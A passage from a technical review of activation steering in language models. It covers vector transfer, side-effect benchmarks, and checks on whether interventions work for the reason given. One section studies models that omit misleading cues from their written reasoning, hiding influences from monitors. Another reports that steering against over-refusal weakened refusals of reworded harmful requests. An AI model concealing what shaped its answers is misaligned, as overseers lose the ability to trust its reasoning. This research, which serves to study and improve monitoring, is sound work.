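Dunefsky and Cohan proposed in 2025 a method that can build a vector from a single example. It does not average any differences. The researcher chooses a prompt x and a completion y that shows the desired behaviour, then adjusts the vector itself by gradient descent to maximise

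log P(y | x, with v added)

In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, this means fitting 4,096 numbers to one completion. Many vectors could fit it, including some that only make the exact words of y more likely, so testing on new prompts is the only way to tell whether the vector produces the behaviour in general.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, included this kind of optimisation in a test of transfer. But they optimised over a set of prompts, so their results are evidence about the objective but not about learning from one example.

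### Getting models to mention what influenced them

Gupta and colleagues tried to stop misleading cues from changing a model's answer. Nguyen and colleagues instead wanted the model to mention the cue in its written reasoning, so that someone monitoring the model could see it.

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each prompt contained one of four cues to a wrong option: a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about how the grader works, or a tip from an insider who obtained the answer improperly. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

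Steering reliably increased mentions only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models. It had little overall effect in Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B. Three models from two families are too few to attribute the difference to size, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

Even in Gemma-3 12B, the size of the effect varied by dataset. Mentions of the professor cue rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Among MMLU answers that followed the cue, the share that didn't mention it fell from 31 to 5 percent. The model followed the cue about as often as before (35 percent of the time, compared with 32), so steering had not simply made the cue more persuasive.

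The GPQA results look weaker when split into gains and losses. The table gives percentages of all test items for Gemma-3 12B.

| Cue | Began to mention it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| Metadata | 19 | 15 | +4 |
| Grader hint | 15 | 15 | +1 |
| Insider tip | 28 | 9 | +18 |

(Some net changes differ from the subtraction because of rounding.) With the grader hint, the vector changed the outcome on about 30 percent of items but produced almost no net gain. The vector clearly shifted outcomes in the intended direction only with the insider tip.

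Where steering worked, a vector built with one cue or dataset did about as well on another as the vector built for it. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the test setting's own vector (0.87 for cues and 0.97 for datasets), but only weakly with the same vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22).

The two high correlations are inflated because both effects came from the same questions and unsteered run. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. Smaller samples explain some of this drop. The evidence that the test setting matters most is good for datasets but much less certain for cues.

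How the vector was built also made little difference. Four methods raised mentions on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. One of them optimised the vector towards a fixed sentence that was about considering the hints in the problem but named no particular cue.

All these vectors may share a direction that makes the model more open about its reasoning. Alternatively, the model's reasoning on MMLU may be so easy to disturb that almost any vector might make it mention the cue. The vectors' directions do not show which explanation is right. Three of the four cue vectors pointed in similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82), but the BBH vector worked on other datasets even though it did not resemble their vectors. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues do not list this control among their experiments.

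They also used the test questions to choose the layer separately for each setting, so some of the apparent difference between datasets could come from using different layers.

### Predicting types in two programming languages

Correcting errors in code gives a clearer measure of success. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) asked models to fill in a missing type annotation, which states what kind of value a variable holds. They started with Python and TypeScript programs where the model predicted the type correctly, then made edits that did not change what the program does, renaming variables or types or removing other annotations, until the model made a mistake. In one case, the model correctly labelled an argument called "config" as a dictionary, but invented an unsuitable type when the argument had a meaningless name.

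The vector is the average activation on the original programs minus the average on the edited ones, computed from hundreds of pairs. Lucchetti and Guha added it to five neighbouring layers and tested five models, each on sets of 100 edited programs that model had got wrong. No type appeared more than four times in a set, so a vector could not score well by steering the model towards one common type.

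Steering the later middle layers corrected 50 to 60 percent of the TypeScript errors, depending on the model, when all kinds of edit were combined, and up to 80 percent when only types were renamed. Random vectors did much worse. Accuracy was about the same on the test programs as on the programs used to build the vector, so the vector hadn't just fitted its discovery examples. The reported accuracy is probably a little high, because the researchers compared starting layers on the test programs.

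The transfer between programming languages is more impressive, because vectors built from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python as vectors built from Python, and vice versa. Steering also almost always beat adding two solved examples to the prompt.

This is one of the best cases of transfer for a fixed vector, and the test's design helps explain it. The model had answered the original version of every test program correctly, so the vector only had to push it back towards what it had done there. This fits the earlier suggestion that a constant vector works when the model already has a better way of answering. The vector might even represent something as simple as "this code has ordinary names".

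Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models were trained on the original files, so steering may have worked partly by helping a model recall the file instead of working out the type.

Lucchetti and Guha also found that, across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer errors when more of the answers marked wrong still passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69). Many of those answers were valid but vague, such as "any", which accepts every kind of value. Steering was better at fixing types that contradicted the program than at making vague types precise.

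The test sets contained only errors, so the results don't show how many correct annotations the vector would break.

### Writing preferences in emails and summaries

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether steering vectors for writing style carry over to new tasks. They built vectors for 36 preferences, including rhyme, sarcasm and bullet points, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The discovery prompts were general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, with instructions to use or avoid the style. The new tasks were writing emails and summarising documents.

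For each vector, Subbiah and colleagues used five general questions to choose the layer and strength that gave the most of the desired style while keeping the text coherent. Some vectors did little or produced incoherent text even on general questions like these. Formal tone, step-by-step structure and rhetorical questions were among the easiest styles to produce in both models. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. The researchers suggest that steering works best for styles that models already use and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the vector is applied equally to every word.

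Many vectors lost much of their effect on the new tasks, more often on summaries than on emails. The vectors for writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly in both models. The vector for tweet style scored near the bottom on general questions but much higher on the new tasks.

Some of these changes may come from differences in scoring. One language model scored style on the general questions from 0 to 100, and another scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2 with different instructions. The researchers acknowledge that performance depends on the judge as well as the task.

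They also kept the strengths chosen on the general questions. A vector that failed on summaries might have pointed in the wrong direction or been too weak for a task in which models normally write impersonally. Trying several strengths on a few summaries would have distinguished these explanations.

The need to retune is clearer when a user wants several styles at once. Combining two vectors lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. The method that kept text most coherent scales each vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies by a fixed strength α:

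change = α × (1/n) Σ v_j / ‖v_j‖

Each vector therefore contributes α/2 with two styles and α/4 with four. This explains why the text became more coherent but less stylised as Subbiah and colleagues added vectors. They suggest raising α with the number of styles, which would mean retuning it for each combination.

### From chat to agents

*Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether steering vectors built from ordinary chat still work when models run as agents. In this increasingly common use, models alternate between written reasoning, calls to software tools and reading the results. Pinto gave models the same requests in both settings and mostly measured how readily they refused. Steering changed this by different amounts in chat and agent settings.

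Pinto measured how much of the added vector remained in later layers, and found between 0.83 and 1.16 times as much in the agent setting as in chat, across three model families. The vector had not faded in the agent setting, but the strength of the behaviour's response to it had changed.

Pinto first described this change with one ratio per model, the effect of steering in the agent setting divided by its effect in chat. The ratio ranged from 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B. A revised analysis showed that it also depends on the steering strength.

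As steering strength increases, its effect on behaviour often follows an S-shaped curve, small at first, then rising rapidly before levelling off. In an invented example, the effect at strength λ is λ⁴ / (λ⁴ + k⁴), where k is the strength that produces half the maximum effect and equals 10 in chat and 8 in the agent setting.

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in agent setting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
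| 6 | 11% | 24% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 94% | 98% | 1.0 |

One researcher could report from the same curves that the effect doubles in agents, and another that it stays the same. A more stable description is that the agent setting needs 20 percent less strength to reach half the effect.

Pinto therefore compared these half-effect strengths. In five of six combinations of model and behaviour, the agent setting needed less strength than chat. In the sixth, which used Llama-3.1-8B, it needed about 21 percent more, although a stricter rule about which strengths to include makes that result uncertain. Half-effect strength is an incomplete summary because the real curves also differ in shape.

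Developers cannot yet calculate the adjustment in advance. In all five combinations that Pinto first analysed, the residual stream had a 9 to 14 percent smaller norm in the agent setting, so the same vector was larger relative to it. That would explain why most models needed less strength, but not why Llama needed more. The vectors' origin in chat does not fully explain the difference either, because in one model Pinto also built vectors from agent prompts, and the agent setting still needed less strength.

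Pinto also devised a measure that ranked the shifts perfectly in the first four models and again after a fifth was added. The measure failed on the first model outside these discovery examples, Gemma-3-12B. It predicted that Gemma would need more strength in the agent setting, but Gemma needed less. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a researcher who considers enough measures can easily find one that fits by chance.

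Steering strengths transfer even less well between models. In Pinto's chat tests, the half-effect strengths differed by a factor of up to 479. Dividing by the typical length of each model's activations reduced the factor to about 22, still far too large for one setting to suit every model.

Testing a steering vector at only one strength can make a usable vector look like a failure. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared ordinary assistants with related models trained to reason at length. A direction that controlled cognitive biases in an ordinary assistant did not transfer cleanly to its reasoning counterpart under the same procedure. Judging by the title, they held the strength fixed, so the reasoning model might need a different strength or a different direction.

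To find out whether a vector needs more strength or needs replacing, a developer can run it at several strengths on a small sample from the new setting. If the behaviour increases with strength but takes a higher strength than before to reach the desired level, the vector needs more strength. If the behaviour stays flat or moves the wrong way until the text becomes incoherent, the vector needs replacing. The developer should check individual inputs as well as the average, because increasing the strength also increases the harm on inputs that the vector pushes the wrong way. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes adjusting the strength to the context and steering only when necessary. This could spare inputs that need no change, but it would not help with the anti-steerable inputs that Tan and colleagues found, where the vector's direction is wrong.

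## Benchmarks across many models, methods and side effects

A study of one behaviour in one model can show that an intervention works there, but not how often the same method would fail elsewhere. Broad comparisons test many methods or models on the same prompts with the same scoring. They also test skills that the intervention was not meant to change, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. But they condense thousands of results into averages, so a method that half works in every model can have the same average as one that works fully in half of them and fails in the rest.

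### Three methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had used only a handful of models.

Two of the methods change activations to make a model perform a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with ten examples, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream. (Wessel's fixed vectors for Gemma work in much the same way.) A task vector is the residual stream at one layer of a prompt with five examples, and the researcher uses it to replace the residual stream of a prompt with no examples.

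The third method, DoLa, changes only decoding, the step that turns the model's output into a choice of token. It favours the tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last layer.

DoLa's original gains on first-generation Llama models were partly reproduced. On TruthfulQA, Llama 7B's accuracy at picking the one true answer rose from 26 to 32 percent, as originally reported. On a second measure, which scores all the true answers together, the result rose from 0.41 to 0.52. The original study reported 0.64, but it left out a step that turns the scores into probabilities.

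Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on nine other models. Pythia 6.9B gained three points on TruthfulQA but lost three on another test of factual accuracy. Of the other eight, five were no better or worse at picking the true answer, and three got worse by two to five points. These results use the best settings found for each model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain them. In the models they examined, true and false answers became likely at the same layer, so DoLa has little to gain from a comparison with earlier layers.

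The tests of the two activation methods used 11 word tasks, such as antonyms and translation, and compared each result with the same model's accuracy when it is shown five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations that reached a given share of that accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90 percent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
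| Function vector, after a wide search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The scores in the second row are optimistic because the search tried up to 64 combinations of strength and number of heads at every layer, or about 2,000 settings in a 32-layer model, and kept the best score on only 50 test words. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations stayed below half the five-example accuracy.

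The failures also cast doubt on the idea that each task depends on only a few heads. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and kept improving up to 512. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Training a model as an assistant tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for architectural differences that might explain the results but found no clear pattern, so a developer cannot tell from a model's specifications whether either method will work.

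The benchmarks used vectors built separately for each model, so the results measure how well the search procedure generalises. This is an easier test than moving a stored vector from one model to another.

### Twenty-three methods and a change of language

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on fewer models, testing 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with up to 500 concepts. Each method was meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was.

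They chose one steering strength for each method using English prompts, then used it on the same prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured damage against the unsteered model in the same language, so the model's weaker Korean or Chinese does not by itself explain the results.

On the smaller model, 13 methods had a large enough overall effect in English to compare. Four of these are not activation interventions: a prompt written for each concept, a fixed one-sentence prompt, retraining all the weights, and training a small added set of weights (LoRA). The table shows some of the 13, with the English result first and the average for the other four languages second.

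| Method | Gain in concept score | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| A-PSR (learned vectors at every layer, with adaptive strength) | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| RePS (vector trained on preferred answers) | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 |
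| DiffMean (average difference in activations) | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |
| FLAS (a network computes each change) | 1.06, 0.47 | 0.67, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.28 |

Most methods kept their intended effect when the language changed, with 10 of the 13 retaining at least 90 percent of their English gain in concept score. But 11 of the 13 damaged relevance more than they had in English, and 9 damaged fluency more. Among the nine activation interventions, each kind of damage grew for seven. DiffMean is the clearest case, because its effect on the concept stayed the same while both kinds of damage more than doubled.

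These counts ignore the size of each increase, so the 11 include full retraining, whose damage to relevance grew by only 0.001. The two exceptions were FLAS, which lost 56 percent of its gain in concept score, and a single-layer version of A-PSR, which lost 15 percent. Their damage may have shrunk because they were steering less. On the larger model, FLAS kept 88 percent of its gain. The overall pattern there was similar, as damage to relevance grew for 14 of 15 methods and damage to fluency grew for 10.

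The task itself causes some loss of relevance, since the model has to mention something unrelated to the question. That cannot explain why the loss grew in other languages while the concept score held steady. The judge might explain part of the increase, because the human check that Yang and colleagues cite comes from an earlier English benchmark. They also chose the intervention strengths using the full set of English test prompts, which slightly inflates the English results.

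A broader comparison in English averaged 11 measures of damage, including general knowledge, maths, social bias and unnecessary refusals. No activation intervention expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompts written for them without also causing more damage on average. With random weights on the 11 measures, this held in more than 99 percent of draws, and in 89 to 92 percent when the weights fell mostly on a few measures.

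This does not make prompting the best choice for every purpose. A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt did, though on the larger model it lowered the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 0.12, where 1 is the full range of a measure. That average could mean that every measure fell by 12 points out of 100, or that two fell by 66 and the other nine did not change, which would rule out many uses. The ranking of methods also depended on the measure, and on the larger model the ranking for unnecessary refusals agreed little or not at all with most of the others.

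### Prompting and more specific requests

Cai and colleagues also found prompting hard to beat on RealControlBench, where many heads tied for selection by ITI. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

| Test | No change | Prompting | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a formatting instruction | 3.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 95.6, 90.9, 89.9 | 39.3, 28.0, 34.0 |
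| Tool use, one request and a follow-up | 13.0, 2.0, 20.5 | 24.5, 20.8, 45.3 | 18.3, 4.0, 26.5 |
| Tool use, whole conversation | 8.3, 3.0, 0.5 | 9.5, 4.7, 1.0 | 10.5, 7.0, 1.2 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 81.4, 48.6, 50.4 | 79.3, 52.1, 47.9 | 84.3, 51.8, 51.1 |

The last column overstates how well the interventions do, because the best one differs from test to test and nobody could have picked it in advance. Interventions led on whole conversations with tools, but only by one percentage point, or six of 600 conversations. The result for Llama is more convincing, since all four methods that add a vector to its residual stream beat prompting, although success was still rare.

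The maths gains did not transfer reliably. All five interventions raised Qwen's score on held-out MATH-500 problems, but none raised it on problems from the 2023 AMC, a US school competition. In Llama, one vector raised the AMC score from 25 to 35 percent but lowered the score on a harder competition, the AIME, from 6.7 to 3.3 percent, a difference of one problem. Both competition test sets are very small.

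Measuring only the target behaviour can also hide a loss in performance. One vector shortened Llama's reasoning by 23 percent, but accuracy fell from 50.6 to 33.8 percent. Asking the model to be brief shortened its reasoning by 30 percent, with accuracy at 47.2 percent.

The largest differences are between individual formatting instructions, and their average does not show them. As in Qwen, interventions in Llama and Gemma were better at producing lowercase text than a fixed closing sentence, which no intervention produced in either of those two models. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference systematically by making the same request at three levels of detail. At level 1, the model should be more repetitive; at level 2, it should immediately restate a point in other words; and at level 3, its answer must contain the characters "(i.e.,".

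A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the requested behaviour, relevance and fluency. Xu and colleagues combined the three with a harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any one of them is. The table averages the results for Gemma-2-9B over language, sentiment and personality. (The averages in the paper's text are somewhat lower for the interventions and do not match its detailed results, which these figures follow.)

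| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

At level 1, both vectors did as well as the prompt. At level 3, DiffMean did almost nothing. Part of the drop comes from a lower starting point, since an unsteered model is sometimes repetitive by chance but hardly ever writes "(i.e.,". RePS added about as much to the unsteered score at level 3 as at level 1, but in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it reached only about 1.0 at level 3, while prompting scored 3.1 and 2.7.

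The explanation may be the same as for rhyme in the tests by Subbiah and colleagues, since an exact phrase also has to appear at a particular point. Xu and colleagues found that the requested phrase was often still missing at strengths high enough to degrade the text. Correcting a wrong fact is closer to level 3 than to level 1, since only one name or number is correct. Making a model more enthusiastic is therefore weak evidence that the same kind of vector could correct its factual errors.

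### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes only what it is supposed to change. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, split this requirement into three:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive, such as fluency and arithmetic.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same where it should.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same under a distribution shift.

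Their test case is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The intervention should make the model answer these requests while still refusing harmful ones. They tried five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

All five methods made every model answer more of the harmless requests. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share answered rose from 68 percent to between 84 and 100 percent, depending on the method. Four of the methods also made every model answer more of a separate set of harder requests. The fifth, which trains a vector directly on examples of helpful answers, reduced the share of these that Llama-3.1-8B answered by 21 percentage points.

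The interventions mostly preserved general abilities. The main exception was the same directly trained vector in Qwen-2.5-7B, which cut accuracy from 62 to 33 percent on MMLU and from 19 to 2 percent on GSM8K. Control specificity was also fairly good, and the safety score on ordinary harmful requests changed by no more than five points in 16 of 20 combinations. Robust specificity was worse, because the interventions made the models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the wording was unlike the discovery examples.

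The finding on general abilities depends on how large a loss the tests could detect. Goyal and Daumé used 500 questions per test and treated some falls of seven or eight points on MMLU as statistically insignificant. Those falls may still be real, and a loss of eight points would matter to most users.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) accepts an intervention only if the data rule out an accuracy loss larger than a set limit. The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy must stay within that limit on each of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Raj chose layers and strengths for seven behaviours in four models, fixed them, and repeated the measurements on held-out questions. Ranked by their effect on behaviour, the settings stayed in nearly the same order as during selection (rank correlation 0.945). But only 37.5 percent of them passed both the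 behaviour and the accuracy checks with a limit of one percentage point. With a limit of three points 72.7 percent passed, and with five points 76.8 percent.

Failing the one-point budget does not prove harm. Suppose an intervention changes 5 percent of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse. Its net cost is zero, but the lower end of the interval is about

−1.96 × √(0.05 / 1500) ≈ −0.011

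or −1.1 points, so it fails. Raj's rule will reject some harmless interventions, which seems a reasonable price when nobody knows which ones they are.

### Side effects that a short list of tests misses

Raj also found that interventions could pass all three protected tests and still weaken abilities outside them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined how common unplanned changes are by steering about 50 behaviours in each of three models and measuring the effect on 67 behaviours. Steering each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical change was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4 over the whole range of usable strengths. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

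Many of these side effects are versions of the same one. A single pattern, running from long, thorough answers to short ones, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation. A developer could therefore catch many of them by checking whether steering has changed the length of answers, but about half of the significant side effects remained after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

Side effects can also be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector is used to steer. In these models, similarity explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects.

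The loss of capability also depends on the combination of method and target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by about 4 points when steering for compassion and about 16 when steering for honesty. The rule for honesty applied strong corrections to neutral text that didn't need them. Another method kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's for both targets.

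### When errors are rare

Whether an intervention raises accuracy overall depends on how often the model is wrong, as in the earlier example of an intervention that gained on hard questions but lost on easier ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. An intervention that corrects 60 percent of the errors and preserves 95 percent of the correct answers gains 60 correct answers and loses 45, so accuracy rises from 90 to 91.5 percent. In the table, both rates stay the same and only the number of errors changes.

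| Errors in 1,000 answers | Corrected | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 35 | +145 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| 60 | 36 | 47 | −11 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | −37 |

If e is the share of answers that are wrong, the intervention breaks even when

0.60e = 0.05(1 − e)

which gives e ≈ 0.077. Below an error rate of about 7.7 percent, it does more harm than good. At an error rate of 2 percent, it would have to preserve about 98.8 percent of correct answers just to break even. A repair that helps today's model could therefore harm a more accurate successor, even if it corrects the same share of errors.

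Applying the intervention selectively can turn a net loss into a net gain. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a classifier flags 80 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct answers. Intervening only on flagged answers would correct about 10 and break about 5, a net gain of about 5 correct answers, whereas intervening on all 1,000 would give a net loss of 37. This assumes that flagged answers are no easier to break than others, which may be false if the classifier tends to flag answers the model was unsure about.

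A distribution shift can also turn a net gain into a net loss even if the intervention corrects errors as well as before. In the first example, if preservation falls from 95 to 93 percent on new prompts, the intervention still corrects 60 errors but now breaks 63 correct answers. A test that contained only errors would show no difference.

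## Checks on whether an intervention works for the reason given

A repair can work even if the explanation given for it is wrong. Researchers often change an attention head, see the error disappear, and conclude that the head caused it. They then use that explanation to predict where else the repair will work, so a wrong explanation leads to wrong predictions. For example, if the COMPASS vector only encourages a model to write out its working, it should not help a model that already does so.

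### A repair that removed minus signs

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied maths solutions in which a model's only mistake was one wrong plus or minus sign. In one problem, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus and got 323 instead of 83. They replayed each solution up to the sign and subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream at a few late layers.

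In Llama-3.3-70B, the intervention changed 13 of 14 held-out wrong minus signs in calculus problems to plus signs. Random directions of the same size changed only one of 923 minus signs in failed solutions across all the models. So far, the intervention appears to repair sign errors.

But the subtraction also changed all 24 correct minus signs in Llama's calculus solutions. On the study's other task, computing determinants, it changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction evidently removes minus signs whether or not they are right. A random control cannot detect this, because it tests whether the choice of direction matters and not what the direction represents. (One result fits neither account. In failed determinant solutions, the subtraction also changed 29 of 68 plus signs to minus.)

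### Activations that the model never produces by itself

An intervention can also work through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that edited activations are often unlike any the model computes by itself. For example, suppose activations have two entries and always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range, at a distance of about 1.41.

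They found such divergence with three common methods. The first adds the difference between two average activations, as a steering vector does. The second reconstructs activations with a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction and copies only the part of an activation that lies along it.

Divergence is often harmless. If an edit adds a vector v to the activation h, and the next weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit has no effect on the result. An edit that changes a number from 3 to 1 is also harmless if later layers respond only to whether that number is positive. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, because an edit that doesn't change the final answer can still mislead someone studying the intermediate steps.

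For the harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network returns A if the sum of the three outputs is positive, and B otherwise. The steering vector is the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
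| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus vector: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus vector: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes the network's answer from B to A on both B inputs. On the first, however, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. Unit 3 subtracts the fourth entry, which is always 0 or 1 on natural inputs, but the vector has made it −0.5. A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that the vector had switched on the network's usual mechanism for A.

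A hidden pathway can also cause what Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change, which alters the answer only in some contexts. They add a third answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. On natural inputs, the answer is C only if the signal exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. Once the vector has activated unit 3, the threshold falls to 0.75. If every test uses a signal below 0.75, the intervention looks safe, but it will give the wrong answer on a later input with a signal of 1. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

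Their proposed remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while training the intervention. For each edited activation ĥ, they average natural activations that have the intended properties, call the result h_nat, and add a penalty:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h_nat‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_nat)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial network, using a version of the penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Interventions trained this way on one group of classes also worked better on another group, and divergence during training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in how well they transferred.

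The evidence that less divergence improves transfer comes only from artificial data. The penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Their example also suggests that an average of natural activations can be a poor target. The two natural A activations average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units output zero, so the network answers B.

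### Learned directions that have more effect than the whole activation

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already described how copying activations along a single direction can open a hidden pathway. The direction combines a part of the activation that changes with the input but doesn't affect the output with a part that would affect the output but doesn't change with the input. Copying along this direction turns a change in the first part into a change in the second, which then affects the output. The paper argues that most feed-forward layers between two communicating components probably contain such a direction.

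Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often learned directions have effects that the network does not produce by itself. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the reference run and the failing run. Whole-state patching adds all of Δ. DAS learns a direction d of length 1 and adds only d(d·Δ), the part of Δ along d. If w describes how strongly the output responds to each entry of the activation, the effects are approximately

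whole state: w·Δ

one direction: (w·d)(d·Δ)

Suppose that Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, but patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21. The effect is larger because patching along this direction adds about (0.85, 0.35), which changes the second entry even though that entry is the same in both runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5.

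Researchers usually train DAS to maximise the probability of the reference run's answer. This favours directions with large effects, even when changes like the 0.35 cause part of the effect. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect shows how much the network itself passes on from that location.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, at the final position after the last layer, where whole-state patching always gives a recovery of 1. The median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching, the result was typically within about 3 percent of it. The models and starting directions were the same, so most of the excess must come from the training objective.

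Across six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations mapped. In one example, the task for Qwen2.5-0.5B was to classify a film review that began "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Copying the whole layer 10 activation at "cherished" from a negative review produced about a tenth of the full change in the answer, while copying only the direction DAS found there produced 86 percent.

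To trace how the intervention took effect, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their values in the unpatched run. The effect of DAS at "cherished" fell from 86 to 9 percent of the full change, so the direction had worked mainly by changing attention at later positions. Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58 percent of DAS's excess but only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching.

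Testing on held-out examples does not reliably reveal the excess. It persisted on nearly all held-out prompts about cities and other entities, because the direction shifted the output in the same way for all of them, but it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction. A learned direction might therefore pass a test with new names but lose part of its effect when someone rewords the prompt.

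Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching at the same location alongside the effect of any learned direction. If the learned direction has a larger effect, the excess is not evidence about what the network does there. If whole-state patching has no effect, success with a learned direction does not show that the network uses the location. This check takes little compute, but it only compares effect sizes. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that the misleading direction in the 2023 paper's toy example has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching, so the check would not catch it.

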